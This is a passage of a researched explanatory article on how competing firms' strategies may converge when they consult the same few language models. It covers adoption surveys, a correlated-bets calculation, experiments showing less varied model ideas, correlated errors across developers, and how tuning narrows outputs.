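# Convergence of corporate strategies when competing firms consult the same language models

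## What does it mean for firms to converge through a shared model?

Strategic convergence is the process by which competing firms' choices of markets, products, investments or organisation become more alike. It commonly happens because rivals hire the same consultants, recruit from the same business schools, read the same market data and copy one another's successes. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, executives and analysts at competing firms have also asked the same few commercial language models what to sell, where to expand and what to cut.

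A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It answers a question by generating one fragment after another, usually drawing each at random from a range of likely continuations, so two people who type the same question into the same model can get different answers. The answers still reflect the model's disposition, which is its stable tendency to favour certain options across contexts and prompts (the texts that users type in). If a model leaned towards partnerships over acquisitions, for example, it would tend to favour partnerships in its advice to every firm that asked about growth.

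The word "strategy" is used loosely. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, finds that most definitions describe a purposeful process in which decision makers select actions designed to bring about a desired future. Such actions include entering a market, buying a competitor or moving a large part of the budget.

Firms consult models about such choices in several ways. A chief executive may talk through a plan in a chat window. An analyst may have a model draft a market review that the chief executive later reads, perhaps without knowing how it was produced. Consultants bring their own tools, often built on one of the same models. Some firms also run agents, systems that can read company data and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The *Strategy Science* essay ranks such arrangements by how much discretion the firm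 gives up, using the stages of a strategist's career. At the lowest level, the model gathers and summarises information, like an analyst. Above that, it proposes options, like an associate, or makes recurring decisions within fixed limits, like a unit manager. At the top, it would propose or carry out mergers and market entries, like a chief executive. The essay treats the analyst role as already widespread but identifies serious technical and institutional obstacles to the chief executive role.

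In most published examples, AI plays a limited role in strategy. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) describes how Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, has AI compare a draft strategy with competitors' plans and give it a letter grade. The chair of a Finnish company used ChatGPT during board meetings to generate alternatives to management's proposals.

### From the same model to the same results

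Suppose ten grocery chains are deciding whether to open small shops in city centres. Five things have to happen in sequence for a shared model to make the chains succeed or fail together.

The chains have to use the same model, or models that behave alike. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. The answers the chains get also have to be alike, and they may not be if one chain uploads its own sales records while another types a single vague sentence. Managers then have to adopt the advice, and doing so has to make the chains' actions more alike than they would otherwise have been. That will not happen if every chain was going to open small shops anyway, or if half of them cannot get the sites. Finally, the results have to become correlated. Ten chains that open similar shops in ten unconnected cities may each do well or badly for local reasons. Decisions that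 tend to succeed or fail together because they rest on the same judgement are correlated bets.

Evidence for one link in the chain does not establish the next. A laboratory finding that a model gives similar answers to a thousand users does not show whether managers act on those answers. Evidence for a later link does not establish the earlier ones either. Ten grocers can all lose money in the same year because of a recession, even if they have no adviser in common.

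The adoption link illustrates the difficulty. Capgemini Research Institute asked 500 top executives how they tend to respond when AI contradicts their judgement. 1% said they follow its recommendation and 16% said they override it. The rest argue it through with the AI, run the analysis again or take the matter to their team. These answers suggest strong resistance to a common adviser, but they cover only open disagreement. A model may have more influence earlier, when an executive has no settled view and asks for a list of options. If the model leaves an option off that list, there is no disagreement about it for the survey to record.

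### Wording, ideas and actions

Firms can converge in wording, ideas or actions. Their strategy documents may use the same stock phrases and order of headings. The documents may also share ideas, such as a proposal to sell by subscription, or the firms may take the same actions and launch the subscriptions. Similarity at one level does not imply similarity at another. Two companies that polish their reports with the same model may describe quite different plans in near-identical prose. Companies may also take the same action, such as building the same kind of factory, without ever having used a language model.

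Homogenization means a fall in the variety of a set of texts, ideas or decisions, whatever its cause. Researchers often measure it by pairwise similarity, scoring how alike the two items in each pair are and averaging the scores across all pairs in the group. They need to compare the result with a baseline, because people who never influence one another still agree quite often. If two grocers each have a 60% chance of choosing to expand, and decide independently, both will expand 36% of the time and both will hold back 16% of the time, so they will match 52% of the time. Only agreement above this baseline needs explaining. The same caution applies to a case that Capgemini Research Institute reports from General Atlantic, an American investment firm, where a non-voting AI called Ada sits with the investing committee and agrees with the team 80 to 90% of the time. Without knowing how often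 any competent analyst would agree with the committee, one cannot say whether Ada has changed any investments.

Firms that act alike may share only a broad category of strategy, or they may also share a market position. Ten hotels can all follow the strategy "compete on quality rather than price" and hardly compete with one another, if one invests in its kitchen, another in its conference rooms and a third in quiet. If all ten instead open a mid-priced business hotel beside the same airport, they have taken the same position and will fight over the same guests. Studies that sort a model's advice into broad categories can detect a shared category but miss whether firms also share a position. A shared category may also do customers less harm, since the firms in it may still offer them a real choice.

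### How far firms rely on the models

Economists at the European Central Bank found that 52% of workers surveyed in 11 euro-area countries used AI at work in 2026, twice the share in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026).

Senior managers use AI too, though most use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) draws on surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of their firms, 69% used some form of AI and 41% used language models to generate text. In a typical week, 28% of the executives did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. The average was 1.5 hours. In Britain, where an earlier round allows a comparison, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. The Bank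 of Canada (2026) found similarly broad use, with 70% of 314 firm leaders using AI for at least some of the working week. Use appears to be higher at large American companies. In a 2025 survey of more than 800 senior leaders at firms with over 1,000 employees, 82% used generative AI weekly and 46% used it daily (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025?*, 2025).

Hours of use are a poor measure of AI's influence on strategy, though, because an hour and a half could go on tidying emails or on the one conversation that settles a merger. Capgemini Research Institute asked about strategic decisions directly in August and September 2025. Of the executives it surveyed, 17% used AI actively, meaning at several stages of such decisions and as standard practice, and 42% used it selectively, in isolated cases. Only 29% said its main role was to extend or challenge their strategic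 thinking; most used it mainly for research, summaries and paperwork. These figures probably overstate the role of language models, because the survey counted every kind of AI, including the forecasting software that finance departments have run for years. Capgemini also has a commercial interest in AI adoption, since it sells AI consulting.

A 2026 IBM study found more enthusiasm. According to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026), 64% of chief executives said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input, though this figure doesn't measure how many such decisions they have made. The same executives estimated that AI already makes 25% of operational decisions, such as price updates and stock allocation, without human intervention. If they are roughly right, a model's output leads to a firm's actions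 most directly in routine operations rather than in executives' strategic decisions.

Records of actual use are not distorted by poor memory or boasting. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, looking at each one six months after adoption. At the average firm, executives, founders and partners made up about 9% of weekly users, and they sent fewer messages than their colleagues. Writing documents was the most widespread task, but large shares of users also did planning and market research. Much of any influence on strategy may therefore come through the drafts and summaries that more junior staff prepare. Chatterji and colleagues also found that, among listed American companies, the largest 5% by revenue within an industry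 were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest, and these large firms are often one another's closest rivals. All five researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors, and their data cover only the messages, not what firms did with the answers.

### How few suppliers there are

The most current figures on suppliers come from Ramp, an American company that handles firms' cards and bills. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of the US businesses in its data paid Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2026. The ranking had changed since January, when Ramp (2026) put OpenAI at 35.9%, Anthropic at 19.5% and Google at 4.5%. By April, Anthropic led OpenAI by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Comparisons across months are rough because Ramp has changed how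 it tracks suppliers, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* notes. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American business, and a count of payments leaves out free accounts and models that reach a firm inside another vendor's software.

Other estimates differ on which supplier leads, but in both, three suppliers take most of the market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 32% of the business market in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture-capital firm a16z, puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%.

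Many firms buy from more than one model supplier. About 79% of Anthropic's customers in Ramp's January data also paid OpenAI, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of chief information officers had three or more model families in testing or production. A firm with three models can compare their answers, but when most firms buy from the same three suppliers, almost any two rivals have at least one model in common.

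The overlap also extends to products that do not carry a model's name. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) traces the chains of companies between a model's developer and its final users. Some companies adapt the model, others wrap it in an application, and the customer often has little view of what lies upstream. Two rivals could therefore buy planning tools from different vendors and get advice from the same model. The paper adds that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be hard to move to another, which helps keep this dependence in place. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) recounts that the pattern was already visible in 2024, when Britain's competition regulator found that the same six developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, had a part in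 over 90 partnerships and investments.

### Ten firms and one bet

Convergence might matter to an industry because it can change the spread of possible outcomes even when the average stays the same. If ten firms each make one large bet with a 60% chance of success, the expected number of successes is six, whether the bets are independent or all ten firms make the same bet on the same judgement. But in the second case, the firms either all succeed or all fail.

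Sharing a bet does change the spread of outcomes. If ten firms bet independently, each with a 40% chance of failure, they all fail about 0.01% of the time (0.4¹⁰) and all succeed about 0.6% of the time. If they share one bet, they all fail 40% of the time and all succeed the other 60%.

Real cases fall in between, and a standard formula covers them. Let N be the number of firms, p each firm's chance of success and r the correlation between any two firms' results, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The variance of the number of successes, a measure of how widely it scatters around its average, is

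N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

Each firm contributes p(1 − p), here 0.24, on its own, and each of its pairings with the N − 1 other firms adds r times that amount. The contribution from pairings grows much faster with the number of firms, so even a modest correlation has a large effect.

Now suppose each firm has a 50% chance of following the shared judgement and otherwise makes its own bet at the same odds. Two firms depend on the same judgement only when both follow it, which happens a quarter of the time, so r is 0.25.

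| | Independent bets | Each firm follows the shared judgement half the time | One shared bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Expected successes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Variance | 2.4 | 7.8 | 24 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.01% | 1.1% | 40% |
| Chance that all ten succeed | 0.6% | 6.4% | 60% |

Halving the rate of adoption cuts the correlation to a quarter, which is one reason to study the adoption link as closely as the similarity of the answers. Yet the chance that all ten firms fail is still about a hundred times what it would be if they were independent. Measured by variance, the ten firms spread their risk about as well as three independent firms would.

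The calculation fixes the odds, p, at 60%, but in a real industry they would change. p would rise for every firm if the shared adviser had better judgement than the firms themselves. It would fall if all ten firms crowded into one market position, because each would compete with nine others selling the same thing to the same customers.

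## Are ideas from language models less varied than people's?

In most experiments that put the same open question to a language model and a group of people, the model's answers are less varied than the people's, even where judges rate each of the model's answers higher. The evidence is strongest for short product ideas and thin for the long plans that a board would debate. Much of the rest comes from stories and word tests.

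Researchers usually measure how alike two ideas are by running their descriptions through an embedding model, a program that converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three products for students. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser have high similarity, since both are stands that make reading more comfortable. A strap that ties a water bottle to a backpack has low similarity to both. The measure can therefore detect a shared idea behind different words, but it doesn't show whether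 two firms would compete for the same customers.

### Product ideas and business proposals

The same paper contains the most complete experiment on a business task. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 50 students in an MBA course at an American university proposed physical products that college students might buy for $50 or less. Terwiesch and colleagues drew 200 of these ideas at random. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, write 100 ideas using the instructions the students had received, and another 100 after they gave it six ideas that had done well in earlier classes.

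The students' ideas had an average pairwise similarity of 0.221, compared with 0.414 for GPT-4's first set and 0.428 for its second. Some of that gap could have come from style, since a model tends to phrase everything the same way. To check, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 ideas and measured similarity again. The gap shrank by only a fifth for the first set and a tenth for the second, so most of it came from the ideas rather than the wording.

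They also applied the measure to data from three earlier studies. In the one closest to strategy, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) compared ideas from GPT-4 with entries to a contest for circular economy ideas, meaning ideas for businesses that reuse materials instead of discarding them. Judges found the AI ideas more strategically viable but less novel. The AI ideas were also much more alike, in both the unmet needs and the solutions.

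| Average pairwise similarity | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Products for college students | 0.221 | 0.414 to 0.428 |
| Circular economy, unmet needs | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 |
| Circular economy, solutions | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 |
| Consequences of an imagined event | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| New uses for an everyday object | 0.172 | 0.190 |

The ranges cover different ways of prompting the model. Comparisons only make sense within a row, because the tasks and text lengths differ between rows.

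Across these comparisons the effect size, Cohen's d, ranges from 0.38 to 5.54. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and by convention 0.8 is large. Pooling the five datasets, Terwiesch and colleagues estimate that the models' ideas score 0.09 higher than people's on the similarity scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.14. The direction is consistent, but the evidence is limited because two of the five datasets come from one study, and every AI answer in them came from GPT-3 or GPT-4. The gap was widest in the open-ended circular-economy tasks, which most resemble strategy.

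The experimental evidence on whole business plans concerns their quality. For *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) randomly picked ten usable plans from 309 applications to a European start-up accelerator and had GPT-3.5 write a counterpart to each. Investors showed at least as much interest in the AI plans as in those of entrepreneurs whom the accelerator had admitted. Investor interest in individual plans doesn't show whether the ten AI plans were more alike than the ten human ones.

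### How quality can rise while variety falls

Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age Americans how likely they would be to buy each of the 400 products. The average was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for ideas GPT-4 wrote from the same instructions and 49.3% for ideas it wrote after seeing examples. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. More persuasive wording does not seem to explain GPT-4's higher ratings, because the students' ideas scored almost no higher when a model rewrote them in GPT-4's style.

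The two results are compatible because quality is rated one idea at a time, while similarity is measured between two ideas. Suppose four grocers each want to win back lunchtime customers. Working alone, they come up with a loyalty card, a salad bar, delivery to offices and a soup counter, which customers rate 4, 5, 6 and 9 out of 10. Then all four ask a model. Three get nearly the same app for ordering lunch ahead, the fourth gets a bakery corner, and customers rate each idea 7. Four ideas make six pairs, and the scores might look like this.

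| | Working alone | After asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Average rating | 6 | 7 |
| Similarity of the six pairs | 0.2 for all six | 0.9 for three, 0.3 for three |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Three of the four grocers now have a better idea, and each has reason to be pleased with the advice. But lunchtime customers now choose between two kinds of offer instead of four. The industry also loses its best idea, the soup counter, in this example, though that does not have to happen. In the student-products experiment, the model's ideas had a higher average rating and also made up most of the top-rated ideas.

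Terwiesch and colleagues found that the more a student's idea differed from GPT-4's most similar idea, the less people wanted to buy it, so some of the students' extra variety consisted of products with little appeal. This favours the model to some extent, but the raters judged each product as if it were the only one of its kind. A person who would probably buy a book holder will not buy one from each of ten firms, so the ratings don't measure how well a product would sell if several rivals launched it too.

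*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) describes an early study in which Doshi and Hauser (2024) compared people who wrote short stories alone with people who had help from GPT-4. The stories written with help were more creative but also more like one another. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran another early study, a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group first circulated in 2023. According to Terwiesch and colleagues, consultants with AI significantly outperformed those without it. Terwiesch and colleagues also score variety pair by pair, as that study did.

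### Toys, gifts and word tests

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung and concluded that using ChatGPT made people's ideas less varied. Lee and Chung had asked people to suggest gifts, design toys from everyday objects and find new uses for household items, and had randomly assigned them to work with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, so the set-up is more like a group of rival firms each asking once than an experiment in which one model writes a long list.

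Lee and Chung reported that ChatGPT made ideas more creative. Their effect sizes ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 in the six experiments that Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues tried to reproduce in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*. Meincke and his co-authors examined five experiments and found that variety fell significantly in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons, according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from their own research centre, the Mack Institute. In the starkest case, a toy made from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas in the ChatGPT group overlapped with someone else's, compared with none in the human group. Nine people in the ChatGPT group independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

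Users may account for some of the similarity, since Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that participants often typed similar prompts. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also old. Axios' *Study* (2025) notes that GPT-4 gave more varied ideas than GPT-3.5, but still much less varied ones than people did.

Experiments comparing people with models from several developers have mostly used word tests, which are very different from business tasks. Wenger and Kenett gave three such tests to 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer. One test asked for creative uses of objects such as a fork or a hammer, another for a chain of up to 20 associated words, and the last for ten words as unrelated as possible. Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, but as a group they varied far less. On the uses test, the average distance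 between two respondents' answers (one minus their similarity) was 0.738 for people and 0.459 for models, an effect size of 2.2. The effect sizes on the other two tests were 2.0 and 1.4.

Part of that difference came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the uses test, the effect size fell by half, to 1.1. That is still large, but the drop suggests that studies that don't control for phrasing may overstate the difference.

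Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 models even simpler questions, such as naming a letter of the alphabet or a city. They rewarded some for matching another's answer, some for differing from it, and some only for giving a valid answer. When any valid answer was rewarded, each model was substantially more likely to agree with another copy of itself than one person was to agree with another. People and models answered the same questions, so their rates of agreement can be compared directly, but naming a city involves none of the reasoning that goes into a plan.

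The "Artificial Hivemind" study by Jiang and colleagues (2025) used requests closer to everyday use, taken from real conversations. In nearly four out of five cases, answers from the same model were barely distinguishable, according to The Decoder. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which reviews this work before testing AI legal judgement, describes the similarity between different models as even stronger. These figures compare models' answers only with each other, so by themselves they don't show that people's answers would have been more varied. For example, one request was for a product description of iPhone cases, and descriptions by human copywriters might not vary much either.

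### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced most of those in these experiments. Terwiesch and colleagues repeated the student-products task with models released up to February 2025. They measured diversity as one minus pairwise similarity, so higher scores mean more varied ideas. The students scored 0.773 and the original GPT-4 scored 0.585. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 0.756, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. Google's Gemini Pro 2.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 both scored 0.752. The paper's remark that no single model came close to human diversity seems inconsistent with these scores.

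Newer models did not always produce a wider range of ideas, however. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 0.495, below every other model in the comparison, because a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organisers.

*IDEAFix* (2026), the most recent test of this kind, tried prompts meant to push models away from their usual answers. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the solutions from all the models stayed within a shared range of meaning and leaned heavily towards digital technology. This bias would matter within an industry because a grocer, bank or furniture maker that launches an app is doing something all its competitors can do too.

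### Which people should the models be compared with?

In these experiments, the human ideas nearly always come from separate individuals, while the AI ideas often come from one model writing a long list. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), an earlier study of product ideas from GPT-4, acknowledges that its human pool combines submissions from separate people and is not a list of 100 ideas from a single group. To some extent, the experiments therefore compare many sources with one, and ideas from many people would probably also be more varied than a long list from one person.

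A language model's ideas may be no less varied than a single person's. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) compared people who used ChatGPT with people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with hints for getting unstuck in creative work. The ideas from any one person were about equally similar to each other in both groups, but ideas from different people were more alike among the ChatGPT users.

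Suppose two ideas from the same in-house planner have a similarity of 0.4, while two ideas from planners at different firms have a similarity of 0.2. If a model's ideas also have a similarity of 0.4, they are as varied as each planner's, and a firm that switches to the model loses no variety. But if every firm switches, the similarity between different firms' ideas doubles to 0.4, because the same model has replaced their different planners.

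Because rival firms consult a model separately, the AI side of the comparison should take one answer from each of many separate conversations. Terwiesch and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its product ideas scored 0.679 for diversity when it wrote them in long lists, but 0.452 when each came from a fresh session, lower than for any other model or method in their main comparisons. A likely reason is that a model writing a list can avoid ideas already on it, whereas in each fresh session it starts again from the idea it is most likely to produce. The near-human scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini also came from lists of a hundred ideas, so they probably overstate how varied those models' ideas would be if ten competitors each asked once.

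None of these experiments recruited planners at competing firms, who would be the right human comparison group. Students and online volunteers are a doubtful substitute. Executives in one industry share training, customers and trade gossip, so their ideas may be more alike than those of strangers. If so, the experiments overstate how much variety is lost by using a model. But executives also know things about their own firms that outsiders don't, which could make their ideas more varied. Strategies also usually come from teams whose members reach agreement over weeks of discussion, so strangers' first thoughts are a poor guide to how much the plans of different teams would vary.

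### Results that point the other way

Even in the reanalysis by Meincke and colleagues, one experiment showed no clear drop in variety. They suggest the task was so constrained that there was little variety to lose. Lee and Chung published a reply to the reanalysis. Terwiesch and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited because the original tasks were everyday ones, designed to measure individual creativity rather than how varied a group's ideas are.

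How people use the model also affects the variety of their ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote down an idea and then refined it with a model. Variety narrowed when the model led the exchange and when it worked by suggestion, but not with a version built around questions. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs repeating. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that people who received a list of ready-made ideas from a model produced personal sets of ideas no more alike than those of people who received nothing. People who received a list of general thinking strategies produced narrower sets. The study also raises the concern that groups may keep producing similar ideas after they stop using the model. If so, an experiment that counts only the ideas people write with the model open would miss part of the effect.

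The clearest contrary result comes from bargaining. Ballestero and colleagues report that Imas and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that AI-mediated negotiations were more homogeneous than negotiations between people. One possible explanation is that the parties to a bargain have their own aims and limits, and a model acting for them may preserve those differences. An executive who tells a model about the firm's costs, customers and constraints may be more like these bargainers than like a student who asks for product ideas without giving any such information.

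## Do different models, prompts or company data make the advice more varied?

The simplest way for a firm to get more varied advice from a language model is to ask for several options at once. Switching to another developer's model seems to help less, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Using company data may help more, but the evidence is indirect. How well each remedy works depends on why the answers are narrow.

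### Why the answers are narrow

Developers train a model on text, then tune it on example answers and people's ratings. The training text, the tuning and the method used to choose each word can each make answers more alike.

Overlapping training text would explain why models from different developers resemble one another, but the evidence is circumstantial. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models. They add that the exact causes remain unclear because developers keep training details private.

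If models share a gap in their data, building another model from the same data will not fill it. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyze this problem for much simpler programs that sort cases into two classes, such as good and bad loan applicants. When a mistake comes from chance in the training process, a lender can retrain on the same data, and under certain conditions the probability that every version makes the mistake falls exponentially with the number of versions. But if the data contain no example of a rare kind of good applicant, every version may reject that applicant, and only new data will help. Similarly, if hardly anyone has written about grocers that succeeded by dropping online orders, every developer's model may fail to suggest that strategy.

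Tuning on human ratings narrows the answers further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and estimated how predictable each answer was to a model without this tuning. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful.

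In their mathematical account, an answer's rating is its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its original probability, so α measures the raters' taste for the typical. A second number, β, measures how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Among equally useful answers, tuning then changes the probabilities as follows:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

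The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. If α is above zero, γ is greater than 1, and the most likely answer becomes even more likely.

Suppose that before tuning, a model advises a grocer to launch an app 50% of the time, to open small shops 30% of the time and to develop its own brand 20% of the time, and that all three ideas are equally good. If γ is 3, tuning changes these probabilities to 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that two grocers who ask separately get the same advice rises from 38% to 64%.

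In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the training algorithm gives too much weight to majority opinions because it penalises straying from the original model. This explanation is compatible with a bias in the ratings, but neither fully accounts for the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. On a scale with a maximum of 100%, the model scored 45.4% before any tuning, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences. The larger fall came before preference training began, so a bias in the ratings cannot explain it.

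Changing how the software picks words can also make advice more varied, but it is a weak remedy. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely words more probable. In the grocery example, undoing a γ of 3 would take a temperature of 3, and a model also produces more nonsense at such settings. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method of picking words that is meant to allow more variety, at a temperature of 2. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8.

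### Another developer's model

Many large firms already pay more than one developer, so comparing models costs them little. The comparison is most useful if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers anyway.

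| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed about 2 percentage points more often on HELM, which includes well-known commercial models, and about 7 points more often on Hugging Face, which covers openly available ones. Accuracy had a larger effect than shared developer on HELM, where agreement rose by more than 5 points if one model in a pair was a standard deviation more accurate. A firm that switches from one leading model to another may therefore gain little independence, since both are likely to be accurate.

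Customers may also be unable to tell which models are closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

The same researchers also had 20 models from five companies rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task closer to business judgement. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the departures from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person gave one CV an oddly low score, every model would appear to err in the same direction.

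Open-ended requests have no wrong answers to count, so Jiang and colleagues measured how similar the models' answers were. They gave 25 models 100 such requests, 50 times each. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose developers are in different countries, scored 0.81.

A more recent study of trading decisions also found little sign that using models from different developers makes decisions more varied. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented market situations, set aside the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared the remainder. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, while sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference.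 But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The remainder also includes reactions to analysts' views and recent price movements, and sensible human traders might react to those in the same way.

### How much agreement needs explaining

Two models can agree often simply because both are accurate. Suppose each is 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. Both are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree 82% of the time.

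Now suppose the questions differ in difficulty. Both models always get the same 80% of questions right, and each has an even chance of getting each of the others right. Each is still 90% accurate overall, and their errors on any given question are still independent. But they now agree on 90% of questions instead of 82%, and both are wrong on 5% instead of 1%. Someone who expected the lower figures would wrongly conclude that one model was influencing the other or that they shared a flaw.

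Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that every finding of excess agreement depends on the choice of baseline. They reanalyse the same two collections as Kim and colleagues, whose earlier paper Garg also co-wrote. The earlier baseline assumed that models would choose among the wrong options at random. Jo and colleagues instead let questions and answer options differ in difficulty, so that a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. The excess agreement then shrank substantially, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

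Models seem more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On some of these questions, about 23% of the models chose the most common wrong answer, roughly what random choice would produce. On others, all the models chose the same wrong answer.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample, because researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models' shared mistakes seemed to come from hard questions, and the excess agreement almost vanished. It reappeared as they added other developers' models, which disagreed with OpenAI's often enough to show that difficulty did not fully explain the shared mistakes. A sample of very similar models can therefore make them seem less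 alike than they are. Neither accuracy nor subject specialisation explained why models in the Hugging Face collection grouped by origin. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture, but they could not determine whether it also exists in HELM.

If every model recommends the same bad acquisition, competing firms that follow the advice lose money together, whether the models share a flaw or the case is deceptive. The choice of baseline mainly affects which explanation the shared error is given. The explanation matters because going back to human advisers would not help if the case would have fooled them too. Testing this requires comparing the models with independent human advisers, which neither collection allows.

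Similarity scores for open-ended answers need a baseline too. One model's answers were described as barely distinguishable in nearly four out of five cases because their average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a more demanding baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and another that compared it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the low end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

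A shared topic and format can produce a high similarity score even when the ideas differ, but they probably don't explain all of the similarity. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the comparison in each metaphor, which avoids the problem with similarity scores. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Models from different developers often produced the same comparison, but people may too, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

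### Asking for more than one answer

Prompts can partly reverse the narrowing that comes from tuning, because the less typical answers are still available in the model. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. They reason that a heavily tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but gives a typical range of jokes when asked for several with their probabilities.

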